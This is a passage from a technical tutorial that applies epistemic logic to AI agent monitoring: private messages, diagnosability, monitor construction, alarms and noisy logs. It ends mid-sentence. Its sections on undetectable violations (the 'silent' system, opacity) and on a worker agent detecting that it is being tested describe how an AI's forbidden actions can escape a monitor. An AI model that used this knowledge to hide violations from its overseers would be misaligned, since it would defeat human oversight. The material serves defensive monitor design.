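Since 000 has been ruled out, a child can know at the first request whether she is muddy only if she sees two clean foreheads. This happens in exactly the three worlds with one muddy child, so when nobody steps forward, the children can rule those worlds out. Alice could not tell 110 from 010, so once 010 is ruled out, she knows that she is muddy. Bob learns that he is muddy in the same way. Cath still cannot tell 110 from 111. But in 111 nobody would have stepped forward at the second request, so when Alice and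 Bob do, Cath learns that she is clean and steps forward at the third. Van Ditmarsch proves by induction that if m children are muddy, they step forward at request m and the clean children at request m + 1.

The father's announcement changes the children's nested knowledge, even though every child can already see some mud. Before he speaks, Alice knows that someone is muddy but does not know that Bob knows it, because she considers 010 possible, and in that world Bob sees no mud and considers 000 possible. Without the announcement, no number of requests would help. In the eight-world model every child is uncertain in every world, so seeing that nobody moves rules out no worlds.

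The puzzle also needs rounds. Van Ditmarsch points out that older versions, such as one from 1942 about three laughing philosophers with painted faces, never settle who should act when. The father's requests mark the rounds, so the children can treat "nobody moved" as an event. Similarly, AI agents that read silence as consent can learn from the absence of an objection only if everyone knows that the time for objecting is over.

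### Announcements that become false by being made

When none of the children moves at the first request, they in effect announce that none of them knows whether they are muddy. This is true when they announce it, but the announcement makes it false, because Alice and Bob learn from it whether they are muddy.

The simplest formula of this kind is the Moore sentence, named after G. E. Moore, which has the form "φ, and you do not know it". Suppose the releaser hears "there was no edit, and the releaser does not know that", or ¬e ∧ ¬K_d ¬e. This is true at both worlds without an edit and false at the other two, so the message eliminates those two. The releaser then knows that there was no edit, which makes the second half of the message false at both remaining worlds, so announcing it again would be a lie.

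A designer therefore can't assume that agents know φ after hearing a true φ. They do know it when φ is a plain fact that the message does not change. When φ is about knowledge, they know only that φ was true just before the message. Designers can easily get this wrong when agents keep shared notes. A note that reads "the releaser has not heard about the review" stops being true when the releaser reads it, so such notes should at least have a timestamp.

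### Messages that only some agents see

Most messages between agents are not public. The usual way to model them comes from Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki, who presented it in 1998 and gave the full technical account much later. As Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022) define it in *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, an action model looks much like a model of a situation, with possible events in place of possible worlds. It has three parts:

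- a set of events that might be happening;
- for each agent, a relation that records which events the agent cannot tell apart;
- for each event, a precondition, which is a formula that must be true for the event to happen.

An operation called product update then combines the old model with the action model:

1. Pair each old world s with each event a whose precondition is true at s. These pairs are the new worlds.
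2. Let agent i confuse (s, a) with (t, b) exactly if i could not tell s from t and cannot tell a from b.
3. Copy the basic facts at (s, a) from s, unless the event itself changes them.

Now suppose the monitor tells only the releaser that it knows there was no edit. The model has two events: *send*, whose precondition is K_m ¬e, and *skip*, in which nothing happens and which can occur in any world. The monitor and the releaser can tell the two events apart, but the worker can't, so it doesn't know whether the monitor sent anything.

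*Send* is possible only at (no edit, reviewed), which gives one new world. *Skip* is possible at all four old worlds, which gives four more, for a total of five.

| Agent | Partition of the five worlds |
|---|---|
| Worker | {(no edit, reviewed, send), (no edit, reviewed, skip), (no edit, unreviewed, skip)} and {(edit, reviewed, skip), (edit, unreviewed, skip)} |
| Monitor | {(no edit, unreviewed, skip), (edit, unreviewed, skip)}, with each of the other three worlds in a group of its own |
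| Releaser | {(no edit, reviewed, send)} and the four *skip* worlds together |

At the actual world, (no edit, reviewed, send), the releaser's group contains only this world, so K_d ¬e and K_d K_m ¬e are true. The monitor's group also contains only this world, so the releaser and monitor have common knowledge of everything true there. The worker considers (no edit, reviewed, skip) possible, and in that world the releaser cannot rule out an edit. K_w K_d ¬e is therefore false, meaning the worker does not know that the releaser knows the file is clean.

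What the releaser learns from silence depends on the precondition of *skip*. As it stands, the monitor may withhold a good result, so the releaser learns nothing from silence. If the protocol requires the monitor to report whenever it knows there was no edit, the precondition of *skip* becomes ¬K_m ¬e. The world (no edit, reviewed, skip) is then eliminated, leaving four worlds, and a releaser that hears nothing can conclude that the monitor does not know there was no edit. The worker still doesn't know whether the releaser knows there was no edit.

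Repeated messages enlarge the model quickly. If the monitor may or may not send the same message again, each round splits every version of the world (no edit, reviewed) in two, so there are 3 + 2ⁿ worlds after n rounds and 1,027 after ten. However, most of these worlds are duplicates in which the same formulas about facts and knowledge are true, and merging the duplicates brings the total back to five. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, calls this kind of merging indispensable in practice.

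### A worker that is sure nothing happened

So far the worker has been unsure whether the monitor sent a message. It might instead never consider that the monitor could have sent one. Baltag and colleagues model this kind of completely private announcement with one-way arrows in place of symmetric lines. Whether *send* or *skip* happens, the worker considers only *skip* possible.

The update again yields five worlds. From (no edit, reviewed, send), the worker's arrows lead only to (no edit, reviewed, skip) and (no edit, unreviewed, skip). In both worlds the releaser does not know that the file is clean, so the worker is sure that the releaser does not know. This belief is false at the actual world, where B_w ¬K_d ¬e is true but ¬K_d ¬e is false, so the worker's operator has to be B rather than K.

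The two models differ further if the releaser now announces to everyone, "I know there was no edit." Only the world (no edit, reviewed, send) remains. The uncertain worker learns what happened, but the worker that was sure has no arrow to that world, so it considers no world possible. An agent believes a formula if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so this worker now believes every formula, including contradictions.

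The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes extensions of DEL that rank worlds by plausibility to avoid this. An agent believes what is true in the most plausible worlds, and surprising news changes the ranking instead of leaving the agent with no worlds it considers possible. For a security analysis, it is probably better to start with the uncertain worker, because that model needs no ranking and avoids the risky assumption that the worker will never suspect a private message.

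### Broadcasts, direct messages and secret copies

The same method covers the usual ways of addressing a message. In this table the monitor reports K_m ¬e, and a fourth agent, an auditor, has joined the system.

| Message | Possible events | Who cannot tell which events apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | *send* | nobody | All four agents have common knowledge of the report |
| Direct message to the releaser | *send*, *skip* | The worker and the auditor confuse the two | The monitor and the releaser have common knowledge of the report |
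| Message to the releaser, openly copied to the auditor | *send*, *skip* | The worker confuses the two | The monitor, the releaser and the auditor have common knowledge of the report |
| Message to the releaser, secretly copied to the worker | *send*, *send with copy*, *skip* | The releaser confuses the two kinds of sending; the worker confuses *send* with *skip*; the auditor confuses all three | The monitor has common knowledge of the report with the releaser and with the worker, but the releaser and the worker do not have it with each other |

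An open copy adds another recipient. A secret copy needs an extra event, because the original recipient must not be able to tell whether a copy was sent. If we leave the auditor aside, the update for a secret copy has six worlds: the old world (no edit, reviewed) paired with each kind of sending (with or without the copy), and the four *skip* worlds. When the monitor sends the copy, the worker knows that the releaser has the report, but the releaser does not know that the worker has it, because the releaser considers it possible that no copy was sent.

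Sietsma and Apt (2011), in *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges*, reach the same result for email in general. The sender and the regular recipients get common knowledge of the message. Each secretly copied recipient gets common knowledge, with the sender alone, that the others have it. Sietsma and Apt also prove that ordinary messages cannot imitate a secret copy in their system, and that forwarding an email to more and more new recipients never creates common knowledge of it among all of them. They add that a secretly copied agent reveals that it had a copy if it replies to everyone or forwards the message. An agent framework that offers secret copies should probably stop recipients of those copies from replying to the whole list.

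An agent may see that two others are talking without seeing what they say, for example if it can read message headers but not contents. Bolander models this as a question that can be answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Each answer is a separate event, and only the agents in the conversation can tell which one occurred. If the releaser asks the monitor whether the file is clean and the worker sees only that the releaser asked, the worker knows that the releaser now knows whatever the monitor knows about the file, but the worker doesn't know how much that is.

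The table also assumes that messages always arrive. If a message can get lost, the action model needs an event in which the monitor sends it and nobody receives it, and the common knowledge in the last column disappears.

### Reading the effect from the formula

With DEL it is also possible to work out the effect of a message without building the new model. The tools for this are the reduction axioms, which turn a statement about the situation after an event into a statement about the situation before it. For a public announcement, the central one is

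[!φ]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [!φ]ψ).

In words, if φ is true, agent i will know ψ after the announcement exactly when i already knows that ψ will hold after it. Further axioms move the announcement past "not" and "and" until it is directly in front of a plain fact p, and [!φ]p can then be replaced with φ → p.

Take the monitor's announcement that it knows there was no edit. The axioms reduce [!K_m ¬e]K_d ¬e to

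K_m ¬e → K_d(K_m ¬e → ¬e).

An agent can know only what is true, so the part in parentheses holds at every world of every model. The releaser therefore knows it, and the whole formula is always true. After a truthful announcement of this kind, the releaser knows that there was no edit, whatever else is uncertain.

In the version for action models, an agent knows something after event a only if it would hold after every event that the agent cannot tell from a:

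[a]K_i ψ ↔ (pre(a) → K_i [b]ψ for every event b that i cannot tell from a),

where pre(a) is the precondition of a. If we apply this to the private message, [send]K_w K_d ¬e reduces to K_m ¬e → K_w K_d ¬e. In other words, when the monitor sends the message, the worker ends up knowing that the releaser knows only if it knew that already. This is a proof of secrecy for every starting model, where the five-world calculation covered only one.

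Baltag and colleagues note that no reduction axiom exists for common knowledge after an event, and they use a more elaborate rule of inference instead. They also prove that, once common knowledge is added, a language with private announcements can express things that no set of formulas with only public announcements can. If the language also allows an event to repeat any number of times, no complete set of axioms is possible. These limits matter little for a given finite model and message, because one can always carry out the update and search the resulting graph.

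### Gossip

Agents that work in parallel often synchronize in pairs, and gossip protocols are the standard model of this. Each agent starts with one secret, and in a call two agents exchange all the secrets they have. The aim is for everyone to learn everything. With four or more agents, n of them need at least 2n − 4 calls, a result from the early 1970s. Four agents can do it in four:

| Call | A has | B has | C has | D has |
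|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | a, b | a, b | c | d |
| C and D | a, b | a, b | c, d | c, d |
| A and C | a, b, c, d | a, b | a, b, c, d | c, d |
| B and D | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |

This schedule needs a coordinator. In an epistemic gossip protocol, each agent instead decides whom to call based on what it knows. One simple rule lets an agent call another only if it does not know the other's secret. If every agent can call every other, this rule always spreads all the secrets to everyone, because an agent that is missing a secret may call the agent it belongs to. No pair talks twice, so n agents make at most n(n − 1)/2 calls, which is six for four agents.

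In DEL a call is a private two-way message, and the agents outside it may not know which call took place. After the four calls above, all the agents have all the secrets, but not all of them know this. Without a clock, A cannot tell whether the last call happened, so it does not know that B and D have all the secrets. Now suppose it is common knowledge that exactly one call takes place at each step and that everyone follows the rule. A then knows that the fourth call was either between B and C or between B and D, since C had nothing left to ask for. B learned everything in both cases, so A knows that B has all four secrets, but it doesn't know that D does. A protocol therefore needs more calls if it should stop only once everyone is known to have all the secrets than if it only has to spread them to everyone.

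### Planning for knowledge

Epistemic planning starts with a goal about what agents know, rather than with a message. Given a model of the present situation, a list of possible actions and a goal formula, the task is to find a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. In Bolander's running example, a father has to collect a birthday present from one of two post offices and wrap it without his daughter finding out. The goal includes the formula that the daughter does not know he has the present, so if she is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office.

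The monitor's goal might be K_d ¬e ∧ ¬K_w K_d ¬e, which means that the releaser should know the file is clean, and the worker should not know that the releaser knows this. In the four-world model, broadcasting the monitor's result fails because it tells the worker too, whereas the private message succeeds. If the monitor has not yet reviewed the log, it needs a plan with a branch, in which it reviews the log and then sends the message if it knows there was no edit. As in a knowledge-based program, the branch must test what the agent carrying out the plan knows. Bolander requires that this agent choose the same action in any two situations it cannot tell apart.

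A planner for one small case can try the possible sequences of actions, but Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can decide, for every starting model, set of actions and goal, whether a plan exists. Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the previously open case in the third row of this table. The table assumes at least two agents.

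| What preconditions may mention | May actions change facts? | Can an algorithm decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts only | No | Yes |
| Plain facts only | Yes | Yes |
| One level of knowledge, such as K_m ¬e | No | No |
| One level of knowledge, such as K_m ¬e | Yes | No |

Achilleos's proof turns Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle known to be undecidable, into a planning problem. The puzzle gives a set of dominoes, each with one string of zeros and ones on top and another below. The task is to line up dominoes, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. In the planning version, some actions add a domino by lengthening two chains of worlds, and others remove the last symbol from both chains if the symbols match. The goal is to empty both chains, so a plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Because the chains can grow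 without limit, a search that hasn't found a plan can't safely conclude that none exists.

This affects ordinary protocols. "Send φ only if you know φ" is a precondition with one level of knowledge, so requiring agents to be honest is enough to put a protocol outside the decidable part of the table. But the result concerns the class of problems as a whole, and many problems in it are easy. *To Be Announced* (2020) traces the undecidability to repeating actions without limit, and capping the length of the plan removes it, because only finitely many sequences are left to try. The problem is also decidable if all the actions are public announcements, because each announcement can only shrink the model, and a finite model has finitely many parts. Checking an existing plan is easier still, since it takes one update per step.

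### Choosing between DEL and temporal epistemic logic

DEL and temporal epistemic logic use the same definition of knowledge, and either works for many protocols. If we list every sequence of events that the action models allow from each initial world, each sequence is a run, and together the runs form a system like those of Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. The two logics differ in what the designer has to write down and in what DEL assumes about the agents.

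According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan van Benthem characterized product update by three properties: agents have perfect recall, they become able to distinguish two situations only by observing events that they can tell apart ("no miracles"), and the same rule applies wherever an event occurs (uniformity). Under product update, agents also know how many events have occurred, because all the worlds of the updated model have been through the same number. Even a worker that did not see whether the monitor sent a message knows that the moment for sending it has passed.

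No product update can make an agent forget a notice, so product updates assume perfect recall and cannot model the releaser whose context holds only the last ten steps. Temporal epistemic logic can model it because the designer chooses what each local state contains.

DEL can represent knowledge that goes out of date. After the monitor's public announcement there was one world left. Suppose the worker may now edit the file unseen. The action model has an event *edit*, which makes e true, and an event *skip*, and only the worker can tell them apart. The update yields two worlds. The monitor and the releaser have not forgotten anything, but they no longer know that there has been no edit, because the file may have changed. Aldini (2024), in *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems*, builds this loss of knowledge into a language for describing agents. When one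 agent privately sets a fact, all the others lose their knowledge of it, and an agent can send a formula only if it knows that formula. The framework combines a transition system for the agents' behavior with a Kripke model attached to each of its states.

DEL is usually the better choice for a short exchange in which the hard part is who sees what, such as one with secret copies, overheard questions or spot checks. The designer describes each kind of message once, and the updates compute the nested knowledge, where people make mistakes when they write out the runs by hand. Bolander adds that a full transition system is often too large to write down, and sometimes infinite, while the action models that generate it stay small.

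Temporal epistemic logic fits better when the protocol runs indefinitely, when agents forget or have no clock, or when their behavior depends on tests of their own knowledge. It is also the natural choice for requirements about time. A designer can use DEL to work out what the monitor knows after the second message, but needs the operators G, P and X to state that "the monitor will know of any violation within two steps", because that claim covers every violation in every run.

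## Stating what a monitor must know

Let e be true only at a step at which the worker edits the forbidden file, as before, and suppose that the monitor sees a log of the worker's activity but never e itself. The requirement "the monitor will know of any violation within two steps" then becomes

G(e → X X K_m P e).

In words, two steps after any edit, the monitor knows that an edit has occurred. The formula needs the P because e is normally false again by then, and an agent can't know something false.

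### Detection, deadlines and secrecy

Control engineers have studied conditions like this since the 1990s, with a machine fault in place of the edit. They call a system diagnosable if the monitor comes to know of every occurrence of the hidden event:

G(e → F K_m P e).

This formula sets no deadline. The version with a deadline of D steps is

G(e → X^D K_m P e),

where X^D stands for D copies of X. It looks as if the monitor has to know at exactly one step, but a monitor with perfect recall that finds out earlier will still know at the deadline. For a monitor that can forget, the designer should write F^≤D in place of X^D, meaning "at this step or one of the next D".

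The opposite requirement is opacity, under which the observer never comes to know that the event occurred:

G ¬K_m P e.

Nobody wants violations to be opaque to a monitor, but a designer may well want spot checks to be opaque to a worker. If some edits leave a trace in the log and others don't, the system is neither diagnosable nor opaque. If the model contains no run with an edit, both formulas are trivially true, so it's worth checking that an edit can happen in the model.

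Opacity, like the secrecy pattern ¬K_w audit, still allows the observer to know that the event has not occurred. Bollig's two-sided version, here G ¬W_w P audit, rules this out but is easy to violate by accident. If the earliest possible audit is at step 2, the worker knows at step 1 that there has been none, so the two-sided requirement fails even if the worker can never detect an audit.

### Four systems

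Bollig compares four small systems that differ only in what the log shows after a violation. We have adapted the names and log entries below to our agents. In all four, a run contains at most one edit, the monitor has a clock and perfect recall, and a run without an edit produces the entry "ok" at every step.

| System | Log if the worker edits the file at step 3 | When the monitor knows of the edit |
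|---|---|---|
| Prompt | ok, ok, ok, ok, warn, warn, and "warn" from then on | At step 5, two steps after the edit |
| Silent | ok at every step | Never |
| Gap | ok, ok, blank, ok, ok, and "ok" from then on | At step 3, at once |
| Slow | ok, ok, ok, then any finite number of further "ok" entries, then "warn" from then on | At the first "warn", with no limit on the delay |

In the prompt system, the log at step 4 has four "ok" entries, which a run without an edit also produces. The "warn" at step 5 rules out a run without an edit, so the system meets a deadline of two steps but not one. The silent system is opaque because every log is consistent with a run without an edit.

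The slow system satisfies G(e → F K_m P e), yet for any deadline D it has a run in which the warning takes longer than D steps. It is diagnosable only because the model leaves out the run in which an edit occurs and the "ok" entries go on forever. Bollig notes that if a finite-state model allows every infinite path through its states, eventual detection always happens within some fixed bound. An "eventually" without a bound depends on an extra assumption, here that the "ok" entries eventually stop after an edit, and the designer should ask what makes that happen in the real system.

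None of the four conditions lets the monitor predict an edit. A condition for prediction is G(X^D e → K_m F e), which means that the monitor knows an edit is coming D steps before it happens. This condition fails here because the log contains only "ok" entries until the edit, so the monitor can't rule out a run in which the worker never edits the file. It will also fail for most other agents that are free to choose.

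### Two runs with the same log

To show that a system misses a deadline of D steps, it is enough to find two runs:

- in one, the worker edits the file at some step k;
- in the other, there is no edit up to step k + D;
- the monitor's observations are the same in both up to step k + D.

Suppose two runs look the same to the monitor up to the deadline, but only the first contains the edit. In the first run, the monitor can't rule out the second, so it doesn't know of the edit at the deadline. Bollig also proves the converse, that if the monitor can fail to learn of the edit by the deadline, such a pair exists. A program can look for a pair by running two copies of the model side by side and allowing only steps that look the same to the monitor. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the deadline. Opacity is harder to check (PSPACE-complete), because a violation is a log for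 which every matching run contains the secret, and comparing two runs at a time can't establish that.

The deadline also determines when the monitor can give the all-clear, which the releaser needs. Bollig proves that a single monitor knows of every edit within D steps if and only if, in every run without an edit so far, it knows that there was none up to D steps ago. For the forward direction, suppose that a run has no edit up to step t, but the monitor still considers possible a run with an edit at step t − D or earlier. In that other run, the monitor would know of the edit by step t. Its observations are the same in both runs, so it would also know of an edit in the first run, which is impossible because there was none.

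For example, if the worker in the prompt system loses write access after step 10, the monitor can confirm a clean file at step 12. In the silent system, the monitor can never confirm a clean file.

### Building a knowledge monitor

So far, "the monitor knows" has been a claim about a model. A program can also compute it while the system runs. The program needs a model of the system whose states record whether there has been an edit. If they don't, adding this record at most doubles their number. It also has to drop any state from which no run allowed by the model continues. It then works as follows:

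1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. When a log entry arrives, replace the set with all states that some member can reach in one step while producing that entry.
3. If there has been an edit in every state in the set, report "edit". If there has been none in any of them, report "no edit". Otherwise report "unknown".

The prompt system needs four states: *clean*, *edit now*, *edit one step ago* and *edit earlier*. From *clean*, an "ok" entry can lead back to *clean* or to *edit now*. From *edit now*, an "ok" entry leads to *edit one step ago*. From there, a "warn" entry leads to *edit earlier*, where the system stays. The log from the table gives:

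| Step | Entry | Possible states | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | clean | no edit |
| 1 | ok | clean, edit now | unknown |
| 2 | ok | clean, edit now, edit one step ago | unknown |
| 3 | ok | clean, edit now, edit one step ago | unknown |
| 4 | ok | clean, edit now, edit one step ago | unknown |
| 5 | warn | edit earlier | edit |

At step 4, the monitor doesn't know whether the file is clean now, but it knows the file was clean at step 2, because that is true in all three possible states. The all-clear therefore comes with a delay of two steps.

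The reports match the definition of knowledge because the set always contains exactly the states the system could be in, given the log. This is true at the start, and each update keeps it true because any run that fits the longer log extends a run that fits the shorter one. K_m P e therefore holds exactly when every state in the set includes an edit.

Logs of AI agents often omit events. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) uses the same construction for spacecraft and adds a step to account for missing events. Before each update, this step adds to the set every state the system could have reached through events the monitor doesn't observe. In the paper's battery example, the set first grows to cover a hidden leak and a hidden loss of charging. When the battery then reports that it is empty, the state in which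 it was healthy and charging is removed, because the battery can't run out in that state.

A model with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states. In most systems many of these sets never come up, but some systems need exponentially many. Suppose a log consists of the entries a and b in any order. At some step, unseen by the monitor, the worker edits a file, which is the forbidden one if that step's entry is a and a harmless one if it is b. Exactly 20 steps later, the log reads "stop". The monitor can then tell which file was edited by looking 20 entries back. Because it can't know in advance which entry will matter, it has to store the last 20, which can take 2²⁰ forms, or more than a million. The model has only 43 states: one before the worker edits anything, 20 for the countdown in each of the two cases, and two for after the stop.

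A monitor on an ordinary computer needs to store only the current set, which never has more members than the model has states, and update it as entries arrive. The total number of sets matters when someone builds the complete monitor in advance, for instance to verify it or to run it on a small processor.

### Alarms

A monitor is useful only if it does something when it knows of a violation. Let A be true when its alarm is on. Bozzano and colleagues separate two demands on an alarm. It is correct if it is on only when the event really happened, and complete if every occurrence of the event sets it off. From discussions with engineers in industry, they arrived at three patterns, which differ in how much delay they allow:

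| Delay | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly d steps | G(e → X^d A) | G(A → Y^d e) |
| At most d steps | G(e → F^≤d A) | G(A → P^≤d e) |
| Any finite delay | G(e → F A) | G(A → P e) |

Here Y^d e means that e was true exactly d steps ago, and P^≤d e means that e was true at this step or at one of the previous d steps. If the worker edits the file at step 5, an alarm with an exact delay of 2 comes on at step 7. An alarm with a delay of at most 4 comes on at some step from 5 to 9, and must be off after step 9 unless there has been another edit. An alarm with any finite delay can come on at any time from step 5 and may stay on permanently.

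The right pattern depends on the response to the alarm. In an example with a backup battery that lasts ten steps, Bozzano and colleagues limit the delay to ten steps because the system must switch to another power source before the battery is empty. If there is no automatic response, an alarm with any finite delay can serve as a record. An exact delay also shows when the event happened, which would help if the response is to restore the last clean version of a file.

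If an alarm is correct and depends only on what the monitor has observed, then whenever it is on, the monitor knows that the event happened. This follows from Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle, with "raise the alarm" as the action. The converse doesn't follow. In the prompt system, an alarm that waits for the hundredth "warn" entry is both correct and complete under the last pattern, although the monitor has known about the edit since the first. Bozzano and colleagues rule this out with a third demand, maximality. For the last pattern it is

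G(K_m P e → A).

A maximal alarm is on whenever the monitor knows. If the alarm is also correct, it is on exactly when the monitor knows. The construction above produces such an alarm if the alarm comes on with the report "edit".

### Systems that no alarm can fix

Suppose the system has two runs with the same observations up to the deadline, one with an edit and one without. An alarm that depends only on the observations must be on in both runs or off in both, so it either gives a false alarm in the run without the edit or misses the edit in the other. Bozzano and colleagues use this argument to prove that no alarm can be both correct and complete in a system that is not diagnosable.

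The argument applies to any monitor, however capable. A large language model that reads the same log can't distinguish the two runs either. If it samples its verdict at random, its chance of raising the alarm is the same in both, so on this pair its detection rate can't exceed its false alarm rate. Replacing the monitor with a stronger model helps only if the old one wasn't using all the information in the log. Otherwise the designer has to let the monitor see more, change the system, or require less of the monitor.

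One way to ask for less is to require detection only in the runs where it is possible. Bozzano and colleagues call this trace diagnosability and give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can notice until someone tries to switch it on. For an alarm with any finite delay, the completeness requirement becomes

G((e ∧ F K_m P e) → F A).

The monitor must raise the alarm for every edit that it will at some point know about. In one battery system, a leak is detectable only if the system switches to another mode while the battery is charged and the battery level then drops. A monitor without memory would miss even this leak, because detecting it requires remembering that the battery was charged before.

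A system can satisfy the weaker requirement and still have a serious gap in its monitoring. In the silent system, the monitor never knows of any edit, so an alarm that never comes on satisfies the requirement. Anyone who uses this requirement should therefore also list the violations it leaves out.

It was essential in the satellite work by Bozzano and colleagues, which grew out of two projects funded by the European Space Agency. In the first, the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars probe. The model had 11 components, 10 possible faults and 90 bits of variables. Most of the faults had runs in which no monitor could detect them, so the engineers asked for maximal alarms in the runs where detection was possible. The tool built a monitor with 754 states, and a model checker confirmed it was correct. In the second project,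 which added the timing of faults, the engineers studied how the probe might lose control of its orientation. This produced a monitor with 2,413 states.

Both numbers are tiny compared with what 90 bits could produce in theory, so the exponential worst case need not rule out a real design. But this exercise used a model that engineers had written by hand for hardware they understood well. For AI agents, building a model that good is likely to be the hard part, and the guarantees hold only if the model is right.

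### Requirements about whole runs

A requirement may concern more than a single hidden event. For example, a designer might want a monitor to judge whether a run satisfies some formula φ from its first step on. The monitor then reports "true" if it knows that φ holds, "false" if it knows that φ doesn't hold, and "unknown" otherwise. If the monitor has perfect recall, it never changes a verdict of "true" or "false".

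For some formulas, a monitor will never reach a verdict, however long it watches. Bollig calls a formula monitorable if every possible log has some continuation that would settle the formula. The table assumes that the monitor sees every heartbeat but has no model of the system, so any sequence is possible.

| Requirement | Formula | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a heartbeat at every step | G heartbeat | Yes, a single missing heartbeat refutes it |
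| There is a heartbeat at some step | F heartbeat | Yes, a single heartbeat proves it |
| Heartbeats never stop for good | G F heartbeat | No, the next heartbeat may always still come, or be the last |
| There is a heartbeat at step 2, or heartbeats never stop for good | X heartbeat ∨ G F heartbeat | No, although a heartbeat at step 2 would settle it |

The last formula shows why it can be useful to ask the question again as the log grows. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, describe a definition of monitorability that depends on what the monitor has already received. After one entry, it is still worth watching for a heartbeat at step 2. If none comes, the monitor will report "unknown" forever and may as well stop.

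Diagnosability guarantees that the monitor will learn of every violation. Monitorability is much weaker, since it guarantees only that a verdict always remains possible, and it is rarely enough for a safety requirement on an AI agent.

A model of the system can help a monitor check requirements about the future. In one of Bollig's examples, the system eventually produces either an error or a signal after which errors can't occur. A monitor with this model can report "true" for "there will never be an error" as soon as it sees the signal, which it could never do without the model.

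### Several monitors with partial views

In a large system, one monitor may read the file log while another watches network traffic. The usual requirement is that at least one of them comes to know of each violation:

G(e → X^D (K_m₁ P e ∨ K_m₂ P e)).

Each monitor can run its own copy of the construction on its own observations, and the system raises the alarm as soon as either monitor reports an edit.

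With a single monitor, detecting every edit within D steps is equivalent to giving the all-clear after D steps. Bollig shows that this equivalence can fail with two monitors. In one of his systems, each violation is followed by a signal that reaches only one of the two monitors, and the monitor that receives it knows of the violation at once. But when no violation occurs, neither monitor can give the all-clear, because neither can rule out that a signal went to the other.

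In another system, the first step is either a violation or a signal to exactly one of the two monitors that everything is fine. If no violation occurs, the monitor that receives the signal knows this. After a violation, neither monitor has received the signal, but each considers it possible that the other has.

In both systems the missing knowledge is distributed between the two monitors, so they would have it if they pooled their information. If they can't, the designer has to choose the signals according to the decision that depends on them. A warning that reaches one of several monitors is enough to stop the worker, but a releaser that needs K clean has to hear from a monitor that can rule out an edit by itself. In a third system, pooling wouldn't help, because both monitors see the same signals whether or not there was a violation.

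### Knowing what another observer has learned

Sometimes the event that a monitor has to detect is itself a change in knowledge. If the worker finds out that a test is under way, its good behavior afterwards may not mean much, so a designer might want the monitor to notice that the worker has found out. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Better Late than Never*, study this kind of condition under the name epistemic diagnosability. In their setting, a system has a user and an intruder who see different events, and the user must detect when the intruder has learned a secret. For our agents, with s for the start of the test, the condition is

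G(K_w P s → X^D K_m K_w P s).

Whenever the worker knows that a test has started, the monitor must know within D steps that the worker knows. The deadline runs from the moment the worker finds out, which may be long after the test starts. The monitor needs to know what kinds of events the worker can observe, but it doesn't have to see those events itself.

In an example by Cui and colleagues, the system can take one of two branches. The user sees the same first five events on both, and the sixth event differs. On one branch, the intruder sees nothing and learns nothing. On the other, the intruder can tell after the user's third event that the system has passed through a secret state. The user therefore detects the leak within three steps, but not within two.

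To check the condition, Cui and colleagues first pair each state of the system with the set of states that the intruder considers possible. A leak occurs when, for every state in that set, the system has passed through a secret state. In this larger model, a leak is an ordinary event, and it remains to check whether the user can detect it. Ordinary diagnosability is the special case in which the observer in the intruder's role sees everything and so knows of each violation as soon as it occurs.

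### Noisy logs

All this assumes that the log arrives intact. Ferguson and colleagues extend the logic with operators for four kinds of noise: entries can be lost, swapped with a neighbor, repeated, or altered. They mention that messages from a Mars rover sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones has caused false readings.

Their clearest result covers logs in which up to l entries may have been altered. Suppose an alarm should come on only if some visible condition, such as an entry for a forbidden command, really held at least k times. The monitor should then wait until it has seen the condition k + l times. Ferguson and colleagues prove that this rule never gives a false alarm and that it is the most sensitive rule with this property. The rule can also be written as an ordinary temporal formula, so existing monitoring tools can run it.

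It is harder for a monitor to rule something out than to confirm it. If the log contains no forbidden commands but up to l entries may be wrong, the worker may have issued as many as l forbidden commands. If even one entry may be wrong, the monitor cannot know that there were none, unless a violation would have left further traces.

Two of the four systems above show the effect of those further traces. Suppose that at most one entry per run may be wrong. In the gap system, a single blank entry could now be an error in a clean run, and no later entry can rule that out, so the system is no longer diagnosable. The prompt system remains diagnosable because it repeats its warning. The monitor needs two "warn" entries to rule out a clean run, and noise may have turned one of the first three into "ok". In the worst case, it has to wait for the third entry, which comes four steps after the edit instead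 of two.

A second channel with a different kind of noise can also help. Suppose one channel may swap two neighboring entries, another may alter one entry, and both deliver "open, edit, close". If the first channel had swapped two of these three entries, the true sequence would differ from "open, edit, close" in two places, but the second channel can have altered only one. The monitor can be sure of "open" and "edit", but not "close", because the first channel may have swapped that entry with one that hasn't arrived yet. Ferguson and colleagues prove that, for sequences of any length, every entry except the last is reliable when the two channels agree.

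### A checklist for an AI monitor

| Item | What to write down | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden event | The exact fact e, and whether the monitor must detect it, rule it out, or both | The model has runs with e and runs without it, and the alarm can be both on and off |
| Observations | What the monitor sees of each event, what the log leaves out, which entries may be wrong, and what the monitor can forget | No two runs, one with e and one without, look the same up to the deadline |
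| Delay | An exact delay, a limit of D steps, or any finite delay | The response still works after D steps; if there is no limit, something in the real system ensures that detection happens in the end |
| False alarms | Whether the alarm requires knowledge, and what the other agents do while the report is "unknown" | The alarm is correct and maximal, and there is a list of violations that it can't detect |

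If the check on observations fails, the monitor needs more observations. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) describes algorithms that search for the cheapest set of observations that makes a system diagnosable. For AI agents, the extra observation might be a log of file hashes or of every tool call.

For the prompt system with at most one wrong entry per run, the finished specification of the alarm is

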